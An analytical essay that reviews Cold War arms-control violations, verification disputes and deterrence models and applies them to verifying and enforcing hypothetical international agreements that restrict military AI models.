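Discovering within days that a rival has retrained its model would achieve little if nobody responded. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point about a nuclear test ban in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?". He thought the debate had focused too much on catching violations. He argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

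In an earlier study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considered four consequences of being caught. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or take military measures that went further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé expected little from most of these. The public forgets quickly. Sanctions impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country may drop them to protect policies it cares about more. Iklé summed up restoring the old military situation as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a violator who is caught ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement.

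Suppose a cheater gains *G* if it escapes detection, loses *L* if caught, and has a chance *p* of being caught. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

If the response only restores the old situation, *L* is zero, and a violator can expect to gain from cheating at any chance of detection below 100%. At a 90% chance of detection, a penalty larger than a ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating, while at 50% it has to exceed the whole gain. Iklé therefore wanted responses that left the violator worse off than before. He accepted that the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

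His bet depends on the cheater losing nothing when the agreement ends. In Gan's model, both countries are better off pausing than racing, so returning to the race is a penalty. The threat of restoring the old situation therefore deters cheating better when both sides value the agreement.

### Four violations and a false charge

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help to run a nationwide missile defence. Such radars took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build, so the United States should have had plenty of warning of a violation. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how the Soviet Union built an inland radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Work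 probably began in 1981 or 1982. American intelligence had little reason to search the area and did not find the radar until July 1983, even though one of its buildings would be 270 feet tall when finished.

Russian commentators later said Moscow had expected the United States to find the radar quickly and treat it as a minor technical violation. The likelihood of detection therefore did not deter the Soviet Union. When challenged, Soviet officials claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, although it pointed towards the horizon. The United States made no military response aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for future agreements, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty.

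American officials kept insisting that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. Koch and colleagues credit steady pressure from the highest levels and Gorbachev's wish for closer relations with the West. By Nitze's definition, this was a success. The United States found the radar years before it could have supported a missile defence, and the Soviet Union gave up the benefit, though a different Soviet leader might have finished the radar.

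Before the INF Treaty took effect, the Soviet Union transferred 72 of its shorter-range SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. It later destroyed the 239 SS-23s it had declared. The United States learned of the transferred missiles in early 1990, about two years after the treaty was signed, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own. Inspectors played no part in the discovery. Hafemeister notes that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they didn't want to discuss missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany.

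The United States concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the INF Treaty's rules on destroying missile parts. It pressed the new owners to destroy the missiles, but did not delay the START treaty. The 72 missiles equalled about 4% of the 1,846 that the Soviet Union eliminated under the INF Treaty. By 1990, Moscow had also lost control of the allies that held the 72. A state could exploit a similar gap in an AI commitment by giving an ally an unrestrained model before signing.

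The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger and stayed hidden for longer. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme violated that treaty from the day it took effect in March 1975. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover.

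During the Soviet period, the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in a booklet titled *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. But the full extent of the violations became known only through defectors. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran one of the main research institutes and left in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Gorbachev, who denied everything, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Boris Yeltsin admitted "a lag in implementing" the treaty in January 1992.

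The insiders knew only part of what the programme was doing. They came from its civilian side, where even managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, according to a National Defense University paper. A defecting engineer might likewise know that a military had retrained its model but not how the military planned to use it.

The programme was so large that it is hard to dismiss as a technical breach. The United States could not realistically respond in kind because, as Roberts points out, it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them. Instead, it set up a process with Britain and Russia to bring Russia into compliance. Doubts about Russian compliance remained when Roberts wrote in 2001.

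Early knowledge helped least with Russia's 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that Russia began developing it in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it allowed a state to test a missile over those distances from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia developed a mobile missile with a banned range by testing the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one.

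American intelligence reportedly noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and in July 2014 publicly accused it of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied the accusation and apparently began deploying the disputed missile in December 2016. In early 2017 James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, told senators that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". That December, Washington announced economic measures against the companies involved and research on a missile of its own. By October 2018 Mattis was calling the situation "untenable". Russia still had the missile when the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

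In the fifth case, the United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation that had probably not happened. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves, but rock at the Soviet test site in Semipalatinsk carried these waves better than rock in Nevada. The estimates therefore needed a correction, called the bias factor.

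Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the correction in use was much too small. Suppose that seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and the correction is too small by 0.2. The estimated yield is then too high by a factor of

10^(0.2 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 1.85,

so a legal explosion of 100 kilotons looks like an illegal one of 185.

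Six American agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office believed it had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie in 1987 by charging a "likely" violation. American measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 supported the larger correction, and Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the original decision, because an accusation relieved the pressure to accept Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

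Inspectors could make a similar mistake with an AI model if they misjudged how often the approved version fails. The Soviet case took three years to correct, even though the disagreement was over one measurable number.

| Violation | Time until the United States knew | Time from then to the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | One to two years | Six years | Moscow agreed to dismantle it |
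| SS-23 missiles | About two years from signing | At least three years | Some missiles remained in 1993 |
| Biological weapons | Over 14 years for the full extent | Over two years | Russian admission, with continuing doubts |
| 9M729 missile | Perhaps three years | 11 years | The treaty ended and Russia kept the missile |

Even the quickest of these outcomes took about a hundred times as long as the one-week retraining window. Part of the delay was a choice, since nobody in Washington thought the Krasnoyarsk radar required an answer within days. Famous cases are also likely to be the difficult ones, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample consists entirely of violations.

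Smaller problems were sometimes easier to resolve. In the 1970s the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old missile launchers and admitted this before the United States complained. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) recounts that Moscow accepted an American demand to start no more sea trials of missile submarines until it had caught up. The State Department reported that Moscow complied. The two sides agreed on this response quickly because it was small and directly related to the breach, and because nobody disputed the facts.

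### Whether the violations mattered

The Heritage Foundation argued in its 1987 paper that Soviet violations were often militarily significant and that Moscow had faced almost no consequences for them. Its main examples were the Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-25, a mobile missile it considered illegal under SALT II. Trade and loans continued as before, while arms talks delayed new American missiles and bombers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) holds much the same view, contending that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process.

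Hafemeister looks at the same period and finds mostly sloppiness. The six definite INF violations on the government's list included two missiles left at a base by mistake and a ten-day dispute in 1990 over X-raying missiles as they left a factory. He considers none of the six militarily significant. He agrees that the radar was a clear violation but says it would not have helped much in shooting down American missiles. He contrasts these violations with the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed, which could have carried 3,154 warheads. He complains that a 1993 government report gave violations of the treaty about 20 times as much space as compliance.

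The record supports Heritage's claim that the response was weak more than its claim about the damage. Heritage was right that the United States had imposed no penalty designed for the radar violation, though it was writing two years before Gorbachev gave up the radar and could not know that diplomacy would work. Its claim of military gains depends on a nationwide missile defence that never appeared. Hafemeister's assessment is persuasive for the INF Treaty, but he had worked for the Senate committee that requested the report he criticises, so he was not a neutral observer. He also leaves out the biological weapons programme, which is the strongest evidence that a large violation can stay hidden for years.

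A government can have good reasons to stay in an agreement that the other side has broken. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that neither the ABM Treaty nor SALT II collapsed because of Soviet cheating, and that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while disputes over that cheating were unresolved. Despite concerns about Russian compliance, the United States also kept learning from flights under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. Those flights helped it deal with Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. A government that discovers an altered AI model might similarly keep an attestation scheme going, because the remaining reports could show how far the change has spread.

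### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In 1963, Moscow and Washington argued over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. They needed inspectors because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley observes that neither figure came from a scientist's calculation. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty and foreign access it could accept.

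A made-up example shows how much the four extra inspections might have helped. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious events in a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. If only one event were a test, the chances would fall to 6% and 14%. Good intelligence about where to look would raise all four chances.

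The calculation does not show whether 28% is enough. On Krass's guesses, it might almost deter a cheater, but even 55% might be too low for a state relying on the ban. A government that thought five small tests would change little might accept three inspections, while one that feared a new type of warhead might reject seven as too few. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

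Both sides of such an argument can use technical uncertainty to support their position. Daley cites the historian Nancy Gallagher on "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles a test by setting it off in a large underground hole. The method was real, but it required suitable rock and a great deal of secret digging. Opponents of a test ban assumed that it would work well, while supporters emphasised its difficulty. The possibility of a hidden password could play the same part in arguments about AI models, because a critic can always say that inspectors have not ruled one out.

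A change of government can affect judgements of compliance more than new evidence does. Krass notes in the conclusion of the SIPRI book that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all gave the Soviet Union excellent reports on its compliance with SALT. The Reagan administration used the same evidence to reject that judgement. A verification scheme for AI could therefore work as its designers intended and still lose political support after an election.

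### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better technology can make these disputes worse. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs. If one government limits its reports for fear of spying, opponents of the agreement in the other country can use the resulting uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increases the first government's fear.

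AI can speed up this cycle because software that is better at finding violations is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. The inspected state must also worry about future software, since its rival can store today's reports and reanalyse them years later. More capable monitoring software may therefore leave fewer arrangements that both sides would accept.

Daley proposes a partial remedy he calls filterability. The monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what its rival had collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

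Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the underlying problem a mathematical form. An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating without exposing so much that the monitoring state is tempted to exploit what it learns. In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may respond with sanctions, sabotage, an arms build-up or war. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the first state complies if

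[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, *G* is how much better off a cheater is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and *k* is the cost of arming. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

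Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and arming costs nothing. If cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period, the rival needs a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the rival needs 75%. If the chance of success is above 25%, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheater so often succeeds before anyone can punish it.

Retraining a model could easily pass that point if the period were a month. Coe and Vaynman assume periods short enough that the chance of success in any one of them is small, so applying their formula to retraining requires periods of hours or days. Hourly attestation would detect retraining that quickly, but the rival would also have to respond that quickly. Their formula also leaves out false alarms.

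In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors' visits to his palaces and to the office that ran his bodyguard. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself from American plots to overthrow him, and that the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. This misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war, after which investigators found that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. A government that refused inspectors access to its military planning model might likewise be protecting its security rather than hiding a violation.

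In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections at any missile-related site, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own sensitive factories. The final treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor outside one Soviet plant that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Attestation that reports only a model's hash would similarly limit what is disclosed. It would probably be easier to accept than audits that require an army's real orders and plans, though less informative.

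### What a state could do about an altered model

Proposals for verifying AI agreements tend to cover how to detect a violation but not how to respond to one. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement outside the scope of their study, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the missing response among the limitations of theirs. A government that learns its rival has removed the restraint from a planning model could lift the restraint on its own models, impose sanctions, strengthen its defences, or try to disable the rival's systems.

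*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects that if one state stops complying with an agreement, or stops proving that it complies, others will probably give up their own restraint too, leaving everyone in more danger. Egel and Vaynman warn that answering one violation with another usually destroys the whole agreement. It also only makes the two sides even (Iklé's "tails we're even"), which doesn't punish the cheater unless it valued its rival's restraint. A government may also not want back what it gave up, as was the case for the United States with biological weapons. If it adopted restraint partly to stop its own systems from escalating a crisis, abandoning that restraint would bring the danger back.

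Sanctions could at least leave the violator worse off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests trade restrictions, the withdrawal of licences to use computing power, and chips that switch themselves off. A state that exports chips could threaten these measures more credibly than one that buys them from its rival. Economic measures did not make Russia give up the 9M729 missile, but Roberts reports that an American negotiator said sanctions played an important role in North Korea's decision to negotiate over its nuclear programme in the 1990s.

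Agreeing on sanctions in advance would save time, though even fast sanctions do not stop an attack already under way. Egel and Vaynman recommend provisions like the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which allowed penalties to be reimposed if Iran failed to answer accusations of cheating and lifted again if it complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an executive council that would rule on suspected violations within hours or days and could call for sanctions or the surrender of chips.

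Defensive measures are the most direct way to deny the violator its benefit. A government could disperse aircraft, repair weak points in its networks, or move troops to a threatened island. It could do this without the violator's cooperation or an international ruling, and before it had proof. But a rival may mistake such moves for preparations to attack, particularly if the rival had altered its own model for an innocent reason.

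Sabotage is the riskiest choice. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, accepts that extreme cases might require military force and that leaders might hesitate to use it. It argues that leaders worried enough to limit their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. That is plausible if they fear for humanity's survival, but less convincing if the target is a rival's planning model that may never have helped anyone attack. Destroying a data centre would also fail if the violator had copied the weights elsewhere. And a state that kept its own commitment might get no help from its AI systems, since they would refuse requests like planning a first strike on a rival's computers.

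The evidence needed depends on the response. Suppose acting against a real attack saves a government *B*, and acting by mistake costs it *C*. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above

*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If calling up reserves would reduce losses by 20 units in a real attack and add 5 in a false alarm, the threshold for doing so is a 20% chance of attack. If sabotage would also reduce losses by 20 but increase losses by 30 in a false alarm, because it might start a war, the threshold is 60%. In the earlier example of a neighbour's military exercise, evidence of retraining raised the estimated chance of an attack from 10% to 40%, which would justify calling up the reserves but not sabotage.

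Governments will often disagree about how likely it is that a violation occurred, as the six American agencies did over Soviet nuclear tests. With an AI model, they may also disagree about who is responsible. Baker and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer caused a violation, and whether a company acted with its government's support. They suggest that host governments report violations on their own territory, which would let an innocent government show good faith.

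Allies would have to believe the evidence too. Iklé thought the public must see it as authoritative and impartial. According to Roberts, the United States lost credibility in the 1980s when it failed to persuade allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A signed hardware record that any government could check might be more convincing than a secret intelligence report. But it would show only that the model had changed, and the accused state could call the change a routine update.

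Koch and colleagues advise governments to decide before signing an agreement which violations are most likely and how they would respond to each. They recognise that officials may not want to be seen preparing for a partner to cheat, but they consider the preparation essential to deterrence. Planning in peacetime would also let agencies settle disagreements about evidence before a crisis, when they might have only a few days to do so.
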